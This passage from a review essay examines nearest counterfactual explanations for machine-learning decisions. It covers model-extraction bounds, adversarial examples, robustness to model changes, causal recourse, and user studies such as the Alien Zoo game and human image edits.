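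The result also does not hold for every distance function. Under unscaled L1, the nearest counterfactual adds 2.67 years in the job and changes nothing else. The observer learns one point on the boundary and that no feature has a larger weight than years in the job, but not how the weights of income and debt compare. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough for L2 and other distances that are differentiable away from zero. For L1 and L∞, their bound is the number of features plus one, which is four for the loan rule. They treat this as a security matter because a competitor could use the answers to copy a model. The difference between distances also means that the sparse explanations people find easier to read reveal less about the rule.

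For any model and any distance function, if the nearest counterfactual is at a distance ρ, every input closer than ρ is guaranteed to get the same output as the original. For our applicant, the nearest counterfactual is at an L2 distance of 2.14, so the lender would refuse everyone closer to them than that. We can't infer this from a counterfactual that might not be the nearest.

Part of the linear result holds for curved boundaries. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, show that the line from an input to its L2-nearest counterfactual is perpendicular to any smooth boundary. A ball growing around the input first touches the boundary at that counterfactual. The ball and the boundary have the same tangent plane there, and the ball's radius is perpendicular to it. An input and its nearest counterfactual therefore give the boundary's position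 and slope at one point, but not how it curves away from that point.

An observer with many pairs can join the tangent planes. If the region of approved inputs is convex and its boundary is smooth enough, the expected share of wrong predictions shrinks like *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)), where *n* is the number of counterfactuals and *d* is the number of features. Halving the error takes about twice as many counterfactuals with 3 features and about a thousand times as many with 21.

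Dissanayake and Dutta have another bound for ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and suppose that the boundary is flat within each of the *k* cells it crosses. One nearest counterfactual per cell is then enough. If each cell contains the nearest counterfactuals of at least a share *v* of all inputs, then *n* random queries reconstruct the whole boundary with probability at least

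1 − *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ

With 50 cells and a share of 1%, a thousand queries succeed more than 99.7% of the time, but the formula gives no guarantee for 300 queries. These results apply better to someone with a computer who can make many queries than to an applicant, who may get only one counterfactual and has no reason to assume that the rule is linear.

### Tests of reconstruction

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether an observer could guess the nearby boundary from a few counterfactuals, using a simple program in place of a person. The program gives each new input the output of the closest example it was given, either the original or one of the counterfactuals. They compared the program's outputs with the real model's on random points around the original, and did the same for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to 5,000 samples near the input.

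On census data, with four counterfactuals and points within half a MAD of the original, the program's F1 score was 0.44 and LIME's was 0.19. The F1 score combines the share of predicted counterfactual outputs that are right with the share of real ones that are found, and a perfect score is 1. This is evidence that counterfactuals can help an observer predict a model, but not that nearer ones help more. Mothilal and colleagues chose some sets of counterfactuals partly for diversity. These sets were farther from the original than sets chosen without considering diversity, but the two kinds did about equally well on most of the datasets.

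The program also can't benefit from having the exact nearest counterfactual, because it draws its boundary halfway between the original and the counterfactual. Given a counterfactual income of 38, it predicts approval from 34 upwards, which is wrong. Given 46, it predicts approval from 38 upwards, which is correct. With all three features, the best single example for this program is likewise farther away than the nearest counterfactual. It is the applicant's mirror image across the boundary, at twice the distance. A nearer counterfactual helps an observer who knows that it marks the boundary, but it can mislead one who takes it for a typical approved case.

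The same problem affects programs that copy models. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, built accurate copies of models by training on their counterfactuals as ordinary labelled cases. Training tends to keep a boundary away from the cases on either side, so the copy's boundary can end up in the wrong place. *DualCF* (2022) addressed this by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta instead changed the training objective to penalise the copy for putting a counterfactual on the refused side, but not for putting one just over the boundary. With 400 queries to a model of home-equity credit risk (the HELOC data), this raised the copy's agreement with the original model on real cases from 91% to 96%.

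They also compared several types of counterfactual on the HELOC data. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original model after 100 queries.

| Counterfactuals used | Agreement on real cases | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by L2 | 95% | 93% |
| Nearest by L1 | 95% | 92% |
| Nearest real case with the other output | 95% | 93% |
| DiCE, with some features fixed | 94% | 91% |
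| ROAR, designed to survive model changes | 92% | 85% |
| C-CHVAE, designed to be plausible | 80% | 89% |

The L2-nearest counterfactuals did no better than the nearest real cases, which often lay well inside the approved region. The two worst-performing methods differ from the others in more than distance. The training objective also used only the counterfactuals' closeness to the boundary, not the perpendicular direction that makes the L2-nearest one informative in theory. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) makes fuller use of optimal counterfactuals, reconstructing decision trees and groups of trees exactly with fewer queries than earlier attacks.

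### Adversarial examples and unsupported counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Finding one is nearly the same problem as finding the nearest counterfactual, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. They discuss DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will make a model classify it differently, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

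Such changes can be invisible because the more features a model has, the less each one needs to change. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the image is 1 point short of another class. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favors that class adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 point, so the class changes but the picture looks the same.

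Wachter and colleagues replied in part that an explanation, unlike these attacks, should change only a few features. They also suspected that the altered images lay slightly outside the space of real images and thought more research on that space was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

Sparsity doesn't fully remove the problem. For the lender in the previous section that approved debts of 13 or more, the nearest counterfactual changes one feature by one unit, but someone who inferred from it how that lender normally treats debt would be badly misled.

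A nearest counterfactual can also lie where the model had no training data, which makes its output there unreliable. Delaney and colleagues report that a later study by Laugel and others than the one that introduced Growing Spheres found that up to 30% of explanations could fall outside the data distribution in some domains. Many of the exact nearest counterfactuals from Khouna, Emine and colleagues also failed a plausibility test.

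These results might suggest that a method has to give up closeness to gain plausibility. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly by running 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same models, data splits and metrics. It measured plausibility by the density that a separate model, trained on the data, assigned to each counterfactual. Among methods that explain single decisions of a classifier, CADEX (constrained adversarial examples) found the closest counterfactuals, but they tended to lie where data were sparser. SACE, which adapts real cases, returned much more distant counterfactuals that fitted the data well.

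But PPCEF, the second-closest method, also produced some of the most plausible counterfactuals. It looks for a close counterfactual in a region that is dense enough, and stops once it reaches one. So a counterfactual can often be made more plausible without moving it far. This evidence is somewhat weaker because PPCEF optimises the same kind of density model that the benchmark used to score it, and two people who worked on the benchmark had also helped develop PPCEF.

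For models that predict a number instead of a class, the plain method from Wachter and colleagues gave more plausible counterfactuals than its only competitor, CEARM, and was about nine times as fast. Searching for the nearest counterfactual therefore risks low plausibility but doesn't always lead to it. The benchmark had no human participants, so it did not test whether people find any of the counterfactuals more useful.

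### When the model changes

An applicant may need months to follow a lender's advice, and the lender may have a new model by then. If the threshold rises from 20 to 21, candidates B, C and D fail, because each scores 20. E scores 42 and would still get the loan. An exact nearest counterfactual has no margin, so any unfavourable shift makes it fail. If the boundary is equally likely to move either way, about half of nearest counterfactuals should fail.

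In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured failure rates close to this. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for these networks, and tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had different training data or a few wrong labels, and others had a different architecture, different training settings or slightly perturbed parameters. The table gives the average share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, with their average MAD-scaled distance per feature in brackets.

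| Dataset | Gradient search | APΔS | Nearest real case | RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.5% (0.69) | 94.8% (1.55) | 99.9% (1.92) |
| Diabetes | 58.6% (0.45) | 83.5% (0.28) | 85.9% (1.20) | 100.0% (1.36) |
| Wine quality | 60.2% (0.31) | 95.7% (0.24) | 82.0% (0.72) | 99.9% (0.80) |
| HELOC | 52.1% (0.44) | 94.7% (0.36) | 83.1% (0.86) | 100.0% (0.96) |

The first column shows results for the method from Wachter and colleagues, which does not account for changes to the model. On average, between a third and a half of its counterfactuals failed on an altered network.

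One group of altered networks had the same data, architecture and training settings as the original, and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Such networks are about equally accurate. On the HELOC data, the five original networks also differed only in this way, and their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, ranged from 72.7% to 73.5%. Across the four datasets, a new random start changed fewer than 5% of predictions on average, but on the breast cancer data it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from the gradient search. Researchers call the existence of several different but comparably good models "predictive multiplicity". The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits early work on it with showing how fragile standard counterfactuals are.

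How much this matters depends on what the applicant wants. "This model would have approved you with an income of 38" stays true after the lender replaces the model, so an applicant can still use it to understand or contest the old decision. Someone planning to reapply needs a statement about the next model. Multiplicity also complicates understanding the old decision, because a different random start might have produced a different explanation for the same refusal.

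In the table, closer counterfactuals are not always more fragile. APΔS found the closest ones on every dataset, but on three of the four they survived far more often than those from the gradient search. APΔS adds a safety margin and increases it until the counterfactual survives nearly all of a large sample of small random changes to the network's parameters. Its counterfactuals were closer even with this margin, so the gradient search was evidently not finding the nearest ones by this measure of distance.

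APΔS does less well when the model changes in ways the method wasn't designed for. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after small changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from a new random start. APΔS also ran out of time before finding a counterfactual for nearly a tenth of the cases in that dataset.

Distance alone doesn't give much protection either. The nearest real cases were about as far away as the counterfactuals from methods designed for robustness, but on three datasets they were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to survive. Under the loan rule, for example, an applicant with an income of 68, a debt of 27 and 2 years in the job is far from ours but still scores exactly 20, which is on the boundary. A counterfactual's margin beyond the boundary protects it, and moving along the boundary doesn't increase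 that margin.

### The price of a margin

Defenders of searching for the nearest counterfactual can therefore keep the search and require a margin. If the lender wants its advice to remain valid at a threshold of 21, it can search for the nearest input that scores at least 21, which raises the suggested income from 38 to 39.

A margin also protects people who carry out the advice imperfectly. Someone who aims for an income of 38 and reaches 37.9 gets another refusal. Suppose we want the counterfactual to stay valid after any error of L2 length up to *r*. The worst error points directly back towards the boundary and costs *r*‖*w*‖ points, so the search has to aim for a score of 20 + *r*√14. The nearest input with that score is at a distance of

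8/√14 + *r*

Protecting against an error of up to 1 increases the distance from 2.14 to 3.14. In a linear model, each unit of protection adds exactly one unit of distance.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, note that researchers have studied changes to the model more than errors of this kind. Their method, CROCE, addresses model changes by training 40 versions of the model on random resamples of the data and recording the probability they assign to each output at each data point. It then searches for a close, plausible counterfactual where the average probability of the desired output is at least a chosen level, γ.

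A test on the HELOC data compared CROCE with PPCEF, which also searches for close and plausible counterfactuals but does not account for model changes. The test used 30 neural networks, each trained on a random sample of data that was not used to train the original network.

| Method | L1 distance | Share of models on which it stayed valid |
|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 65.4% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 92.9% |
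| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 96.6% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 3.25 | 97.7% |

The first step raised robustness by 27.5 percentage points and distance by 22%. Going from there to γ = 0.9 increased the distance by another 48% but raised robustness by less than five points. On the diabetes data, CROCE at γ = 0.7 was more robust than PPCEF and slightly closer by L1, though farther by L2. With logistic regression, a linear model, robustness on the HELOC data rose from 41.7% to 99.9%, but this required a much larger increase in distance, with the L1 distance nearly doubling.

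In the broader benchmark from Kostrzewa and Zięba, RobX, a method from 2022, was almost perfectly robust, but its counterfactuals were about 1.7 to 3 times as far away as those from the gradient search. The table above shows RobX's balanced setting. A stricter setting raised the distance on the HELOC data by a further 43%, although the balanced setting already had almost no failures.

Whether the margin is worth having depends on how bad failure would be. For an applicant, a needlessly large raise may be harder to get than a second chance to apply. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, so that the applicant wouldn't need a margin against new models. The case for a margin supports changing what counts as valid from "approved by this model" to "approved by most of the models the lender might soon be using", and then minimising distance as before. It doesn't support choosing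 the farther of two counterfactuals in general.

### The smallest difference and the cheapest action

A margin doesn't help if the distance measures the wrong thing. For someone who wants recourse, it should measure how difficult an action is, and one action can change several features at once.

Suppose each additional year in the job brings a raise of 2. Waiting *a* years then adds 3*a* points directly and 2*a* through income, so the applicant needs 5*a* = 8, or 1.6 years. The applicant then has an income of 33.2, a debt of 12 and 3.6 years in the job, for a score of 20. The L1 distance from the starting point is 1.6 + 3.2 = 4.8. The L1-nearest counterfactual is only 2.67 away, but it requires waiting 2.67 years with no change in income. An applicant who followed it would be approved, but would wait about a year longer than necessary. The farther point takes less effort to reach because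 the raises come without extra action.

Karimi has therefore argued, with other colleagues, that recourse should look for the cheapest action instead of the smallest difference in features. In symbols, the search becomes

min over *a*: cost(*a*) subject to *f*(*x*(*a*)) = *y′*

where *x*(*a*) is the person's file after action *a* has had all its effects. This is still a search for a minimum, so the idea of asking as little as possible of the applicant survives. The distance between the two files no longer measures what is being asked.

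The new search requires a causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out because they are hard to build accurately and hard to explain to the public. They added that an applicant checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one, since it is sensible to treat recording errors as independent. But they allowed that an accurate causal model could help an expert such as a doctor choosing an intervention for a patient. An applicant looking for a way to get a loan is in much the same position as the doctor, because the applicant also has to choose what to change.

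Simple causal rules can exclude many counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues checked the counterfactuals their method generated from census data against two such rules: a person who gains a degree must also get older, and nobody can lose a degree. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke one of these rules, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. Among people who already had advanced degrees, the share was close to half, because many counterfactuals gave them a lower degree. The method searched for diversity as well as closeness, so the rate may differ for the nearest counterfactuals.

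### What a closest-counterfactual rule can guarantee

The results so far depend on particular models and distance functions. Amgoud and Cooper instead ask what any explanation method can guarantee. They list nine properties that a method might have, work out which combinations are possible, and find five types of counterfactual explanation. Whatever its distance function, every rule that picks the closest counterfactual produces explanations of the same type, which they call "credulous sufficient reasons".

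A credulous reason lists new values that change the output for this particular person. "An income of 38" is one for our applicant. It may not work for other people, and someone with an income of 38, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job would score only 4. A "sceptical" sufficient reason lists new values that change the output whatever the remaining features are. If no applicant's debt can exceed 100, an income of 220 is a sceptical reason, because it guarantees a score of at least 220 − 200 + 0 = 20.

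The farther counterfactual supports a stronger claim. Someone who hears "anyone with an income of 220 gets the loan" can predict the decision for every applicant with that income, but they can't predict other people's decisions from "you would have got it with 38". Amgoud and Cooper therefore describe credulous reasons as less discriminating. For our applicant, though, 38 is far more useful advice than 220, and they can learn more from it about how the lender treats people like them.

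Choosing a different distance function can't remove this limitation. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet all three of these conditions: it always returns an explanation, it uses only values that the person doesn't already have, and those values are guaranteed to change the output for everyone. Closest-counterfactual rules don't meet the third. The nearest counterfactual is sometimes also a sceptical reason, but its nearness doesn't guarantee this.

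They suggest that people might prefer a "necessary reason", which names a part of the person's file that couldn't have been replaced with anything else without changing the output. They base this on findings that people like short explanations, not on a test of the five types. Our applicant has no such reason. Changing income from 30 to 29 still leads to a refusal, and each of the other features can also be changed in some way that leaves the refusal in place.

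Amgoud and Cooper also compare how hard it is to check an explanation. For models that can be written as a logical formula over yes-or-no features, checking that a counterfactual is valid takes only about as many steps as there are features. Checking that it is the closest is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An applicant who doubts that an income of 38 would have been enough can ask the lender to run the model once with that income. To confirm that no smaller change would have worked, they would need access to the whole model and possibly a lot of computing time.

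## Experiments on what people learn and what counterfactuals they make

A program can reconstruct a linear rule from one nearest counterfactual, but people don't use algebra to work out the rule from the advice they get. In one of the few studies to compare what people learn from nearer and farther counterfactuals, Kuhl and colleagues used an online game called the Alien Zoo. People given the nearer counterfactuals did better, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

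### The Alien Zoo

Each player starts with a pack of ten aliens and has to work out what to feed them, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The diet determines a growth rate between 0 and 2, which multiplies the size of the pack. The game lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, the player sees their last two diets, each next to a counterfactual, which is a diet that would have given a better result.

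Players never saw the rule behind the growth rate. Growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference. Kuhl and colleagues trained a decision tree on examples of this rule, and the tree set the growth rates during the game.

One group received the closest counterfactual, and the other received the closest one in the tree's training data, a simple way to make counterfactuals computationally plausible. The training data contained at most a third of the possible diets so that the two kinds of suggestion would differ.

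Suppose a player chooses five leaves of plant 2, five of plant 4 and three of plant 5. Neither condition holds, so plant 2 has no effect. If the tree has learned the rule, the closest suggestion is to add one leaf of plant 5 and change nothing else. If that exact diet isn't in the training data, a player in the other group gets a different suggestion, perhaps one that changes plants 1 and 3, which don't matter.

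Kuhl and colleagues expected the training-data group to do better because seeing typical diets should give players a more accurate picture of the data. They predicted that this group would grow larger packs, decide faster, name the relevant plants more accurately and find the suggestions more useful.

They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each group started with 50 players. They excluded 26 players who had rushed, failed attention checks or given repetitive answers, using criteria set in advance. The exclusions were somewhat uneven, leaving 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

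The gap in pack size between the groups changed significantly over the game, in favour of the closest group (*p* = .017), but the groups did not differ significantly when averaged over all 12 rounds (*p* = .112). The advantage appeared at the end, when the closest group's packs were larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 (*p* = .012) and by 1.10 in round 12 (*p* < .001).

The round 11 result is less reliable than it looks. Kuhl and colleagues write that they corrected these tests for multiple comparisons, but .012 is the p-value an uncorrected test would give, assuming the test statistics printed for the two rounds are swapped, as they seem to be. Correcting for 12 rounds would raise it to about .14. The round 12 result would stay below .001.

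Pack growth compounds, so a widening gap in pack size also doesn't have to mean that one group was learning faster. A pack of 10 that grows by 20% every round reaches 89 after 12 rounds, while one that grows by 10% reaches 31. If the closest group had found slightly better diets early on and then learned nothing more, the gap would still have widened. The larger packs show that these players chose better diets at some point, but they don't show when the players learned to do so.

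After the game, players said which plants they thought were relevant and which were irrelevant. Players answering at random would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average.

| Measure | Closest | Training data | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about which plants were relevant | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Correct answers about which plants were irrelevant | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
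| Rating of how far the suggestions helped, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |

Only the training-data group, which saw the farther counterfactuals, did better than chance at naming the relevant plants (*p* = .005, against .331 for the closest group). But the two groups' scores did not differ reliably, and both groups beat chance on the irrelevant plants. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that either kind of counterfactual led to better explicit knowledge than the other. The groups also did not differ in how quickly they made decisions, though both sped up.

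So the experiment supports the closest counterfactuals over ones from the training data, at least for choosing good diets. This doesn't by itself confirm the nearness hypothesis, because distance, sparsity and whether the suggestion came from the training data all varied together, and any of them could have produced the result. A suggestion from the training data can't be nearer than the closest one and is usually farther away, but it may also change more plants.

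Kuhl and colleagues propose that larger differences between a player's diet and the suggestion may have been harder to process, or that a near miss may have motivated players to improve. The game's layout may also have mattered, because the screen for choosing the next diet showed the player's previous diet but, by their description, not the suggestion. A player who had to remember "one more leaf of plant 5" could follow the suggestion more easily than one who had to remember changes to four plants. A cleaner experiment would change the same number of plants in both groups and take both kinds of suggestion from the training data.

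The players were also novices in an invented world, with no idea what aliens normally eat, so a typical diet looked no more sensible to them than an odd one. A loan officer who has read thousands of applications might learn more from realistic counterfactuals than from slightly nearer, stranger ones. And players could change any plant without affecting the others, unlike an applicant who can't get a raise without changing jobs.

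In an earlier study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), the same researchers compared players who saw the closest counterfactuals with players who saw no explanation. Players without explanations learned so little in the first experiment that the researchers ran a second one with simpler data. The researchers report that the counterfactuals helped, but this comparison can't show whether nearness was the reason.

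### A second version of the game

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, adapted the game to compare two methods. Players had to improve the diet of a single alien on each of three planets, and every leaf they added used up part of a fixed budget. After a failed attempt, they could press a "Help" button to see a counterfactual. One group saw counterfactuals from DiCE, which looks for several varied ones. Another group saw counterfactuals from UFCE (user feedback-based counterfactual explanation), which searches within ranges the player has set. UFCE can return several counterfactuals, and the researchers showed players the nearest. A control group got no help.

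The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 in the control group. The UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group (*p* = .022), and both scored higher than the control group. Both also named the relevant and irrelevant plants more accurately than the control group, but they did not differ from each other on this measure. The original game also produced a difference in players' performance but not in what they could say about the rule.

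The players with DiCE more often changed the two plants that had no effect. That fits the idea that farther counterfactuals distract people with needless changes, but the methods differ in how they search as well as in how near their results are. The budget also favours small changes. If one suggestion requires three more leaves and another requires eight, a player who follows the first has more money for the next planet, even if they would learn nothing from either. This advantage is realistic for someone who wants to act on a decision, since bigger changes usually do cost more, but it makes the score less useful as a measure of understanding.

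### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test of learning is to take the explanations away and ask people to predict the model's outputs on new cases. Tompkins, Singh and Miller used this test in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, with 208 people recruited online. Each participant studied eight credit applicants with the model's decisions and zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals per applicant, then predicted the decisions on eight new applicants.

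One approved applicant, for example, had a risk score of 78. According to the first counterfactual, a score of 68 would have led to a refusal. The second kept the score at 78 but raised the number of recently opened credit lines from 3 to 5 and the share of instalment loans from 29% to 37%.

People who saw two counterfactuals per applicant predicted better than those who saw one, four or eight. The researchers also varied how much the counterfactuals in a set overlapped in the features they changed, but this made no difference.

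The program chose counterfactuals by MAD-scaled L1 distance. If the first was the nearest, the second was at least as far away, but adding it still improved people's predictions. This supports Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that several counterfactuals can be more informative than the single closest one. It doesn't show that the second alone would have been better than the first alone, because nobody saw the second without the first.

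Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, varied the distance function. They gave 64 students half an hour to explore ten cases described by five features, labelled only A to E, three of which determined the outcome. Whenever a student asked, the program returned ten nearby counterfactuals, measured by a weighted L1 distance. One group had equal weights, another had weights that changed at random, and a third set the weights with sliders.

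The students then had to name the features that mattered, predict outcomes for new cases and pick changes that would reverse an outcome. The three groups scored 7.73, 7.67 and 7.43 out of 10, with no reliable difference. So the weights, which decide what counts as near, had no visible effect on learning. But students could request as many sets as they liked, and most did well on the test, which left little room for the weights to affect scores. A poor distance function would do much more harm to an applicant who receives only one explanation.

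Another way to include farther counterfactuals is to give a range. Our loan applicant could hear that any income between 38 and 60 would have been enough, rather than just that 38 would have been. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with help from a model. Participants saw ten features of each house and the model's predicted price. One group got no explanation, and each of the others got either an importance score for each feature, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges.

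When people could see the model's price, those given ranges made smaller errors than the control group, which got no explanation. People given single counterfactuals also seemed to do slightly better than the control group, but this could have been chance (*p* = .079). Röber and colleagues write that their results "firmly establish the superiority" of ranges, which is too strong, because the groups that received different explanations did not differ reliably from one another.

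In the next part of the experiment, participants saw only the features and had to guess the true price and the price the model would predict. None of the explanations helped with either. The earlier improvement may therefore have come from participants trusting the model more. The model was usually more accurate than they were, so anyone who stayed closer to its price would have made smaller errors without understanding how it worked. The group with ranges also chose to rely on the model more often than the control group when it could see all the features.

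People may also learn from examples that don't change the output. An "alterfactual" changes only features that are irrelevant to the model, as in "the lender would still have refused you if you had lived in another town". *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) reports an experiment with image classifiers in which people who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's outputs better than people who saw counterfactuals, by about half a standard deviation. People who saw both kinds also did better than those who saw only counterfactuals. The groups did not differ in how well they understood which features mattered.

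An alterfactual isn't a valid counterfactual in the usual sense, so this doesn't count directly against the nearness hypothesis. But it shows people which features are irrelevant, and they can't infer that from a nearest counterfactual that leaves those features unchanged.

### What people draw when they make their own

In all these experiments, a program chose the examples that people received. Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make counterfactuals and compared them with the output of several algorithms. The researchers trained one neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with about 99% accuracy, and another to recognise drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, with about 97% accuracy. They then picked 50 digits and 30 drawings at random from the networks' mistakes.

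A participant might see a 5 that the network had labelled as a 3, and would try to help the network recognise it as a 5 by drawing on the image or erasing parts of it with a cursor. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and half of them were told to make the smallest changes needed. Together with five participants in a pilot study, they produced 2,250 edited images.

The researchers ran four algorithms on the same images. Min-Edit, from Wachter and colleagues, looks for the smallest change. CEM-PN and VLK also keep changes small, but they penalise images that a network trained on real examples can't reconstruct well. VLK also pulls the image towards typical members of the new class. Revise searches compressed codes, then redraws the image from the code it finds, so it can change every part of the image.

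On the digits, people made larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both L1 and L2 distance (*p* < .001 in each case). Revise made larger changes than people by L1 and about equally large ones by L2. The students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than Min-Edit. The pilot with drawings gave a similar pattern.

Delaney and colleagues also measured how well each edited image represented its new class. The table gives three of their five measures, with digits first and drawings second. Higher values are better in every column.

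| Source of the edit | Network's confidence in the intended label | Value as training examples | Fit with nearby data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 / 0.34 | 42.7% / 41.3% | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 / 0.19 | 43.2% / 41.5% | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| VLK | 0.66 / 0.31 | 49.3% / 45.9% | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Revise | 0.33 / 0.16 | 45.8% / 49.4% | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.94 / 0.71 | 50.1% / 56.0% | 0.06 / 0.05 |

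For the first measure, the researchers ran the network many times with random units switched off and averaged its confidence. For the second, they trained a simple classifier only on the edited images and tested it on real ones. A score of 50% means this classifier was half as accurate as one trained on prototypes, which are real images chosen to represent each class. The third measure is based on the local outlier factor.

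People did best on the first two measures, but Revise and VLK did better on the third. The high confidence shows that people's edits usually went well past the decision boundary, whereas a search for the smallest change is designed to stop just after crossing it.

The researchers then measured how similarly the network treated each edited image and the prototypes of its new class. For both digits and drawings, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's edits. The network had labelled one drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that produced an answer changed a few pixels in ways that nobody would notice.

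Before making these comparisons, Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits of each image into one. This can't have inflated the distances, because an average edit is never farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made people look better at producing typical digits than they are, since an average of 42 fives probably looks more like a typical 5 than most of the individual drawings do.

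People made the image look like a good example of the right class instead of making small edits, both when they were free to choose and when they were told to keep the edits small. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally explain a mistake by finding the smallest change that would have prevented it.

A defender of nearness could reasonably reply that these results count against pixel distance, not against nearness in general. Adding rotor blades changes many pixels but only one part of a helicopter, so the edit may be small by a distance function that counts parts. Delaney and colleagues accept something like this when they write that people make minimal changes "in a semantic space, rather than a pixel space". But they measured how close the edits were to prototypes, not whether they were the smallest sufficient changes in a more meaningful space, so this reply still needs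 evidence.

The other reply is that the students couldn't have found the smallest change even if they had wanted to. As Delaney and colleagues describe the procedure, the network gave no feedback on an edit, so students couldn't tell when they had changed enough. Someone who doesn't know where the network's decision boundary is has a good reason to go well past it. The instructions also asked the students to help the program, which is closer to correcting a mistake than to explaining one.

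None of this shows that larger edits teach people more about a model. Nobody in the study was tested on the network after seeing the edited images. The students didn't know how the network worked, so their edits reflect what they knew about digits and helicopters. A well-drawn 5 shows what a 5 looks like, but not why the network mistook this particular 5 for a 3. A smaller edit might show that closing a gap in one of its strokes would have been enough to correct the mistake. But people learn nothing from a change they can't see, however close it is to the boundary.

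Some evidence suggests that typical examples help the people who receive them. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook had 1,150 people draw objects for a classifier. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, people reported better understanding after seeing typical examples of the same object, but not after seeing similar drawings of other objects. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that prototypes helped people predict how a model would treat altered inputs, while a method based on the decision boundary had no clear benefit. Neither experiment compared a near counterfactual with a far one.

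### Playing well without knowing the rule

The Alien Zoo players given the closest counterfactuals grew larger packs but were no better at naming the plants that mattered. These results are compatible because players can succeed without understanding the whole rule. A player who always feeds plenty of plants 2 and 5 gets the best growth and may never find out that plant 4 matters, since either plant 4 or plant 5 can satisfy the condition.

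The closest counterfactuals could even keep a player from finding out that other diets also work. Once a diet has four leaves of plant 5, the smallest improvement is to add more of plant 2, so the suggestions need not involve plant 4 again. Suggestions from the training data vary more and may show that other diets work. This would explain why the group that saw them seemed slightly better at naming the relevant plants, if the difference was real. But someone who knew only about plants 2 and 5 would still have classified four of the five plants correctly, and both groups averaged about three, so most players evidently hadn't learned even about those two.

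An applicant who only wants to get the loan next year is like a player who wants a larger pack, and doesn't need to know the full rule. An applicant who suspects that the lender used an improper reason needs to know which facts affected the decision, and the Alien Zoo results showed no advantage for nearer counterfactuals in learning this. Predicting decisions about other people is a third task, and the experiments that measured it did not compare nearer single counterfactuals with farther ones.

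The image edits are also consistent with the Alien Zoo result. The students knew what a 5 looks like but not where the network's boundary was, so they aimed for the middle of the class. The players had never seen a good alien diet and depended on the model to show them one, so a small correction to their own diet may have been easier to use. The two results would conflict if people who studied the students' edits then predicted the network's labels better than people who studied smaller but equally visible edits, but Delaney and colleagues did not test this.

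## What people accept, prefer and say they would act on

A refused applicant can learn little about a lender's rule from a counterfactual and still find it a convincing reason for the refusal, prefer it to another explanation, or plan to act on it. An applicant can also have one of these reactions without the others. For example, they may accept that a company president would have got the loan but not intend to become one. In an experiment on car loans, participants answered separate questions about whether they accepted a counterfactual and whether they would act on it. The counterfactual's distance affected only their answers about acting.

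### Refusing people a car loan

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan, had no other loans and earned less than ten million yen a year. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They described themselves using 16 features, such as education, job title, years of service, daily hours of telework and English test score. Two weeks later, every participant received a refusal and five "ideal profiles", each shown beside their own profile with the differences highlighted.

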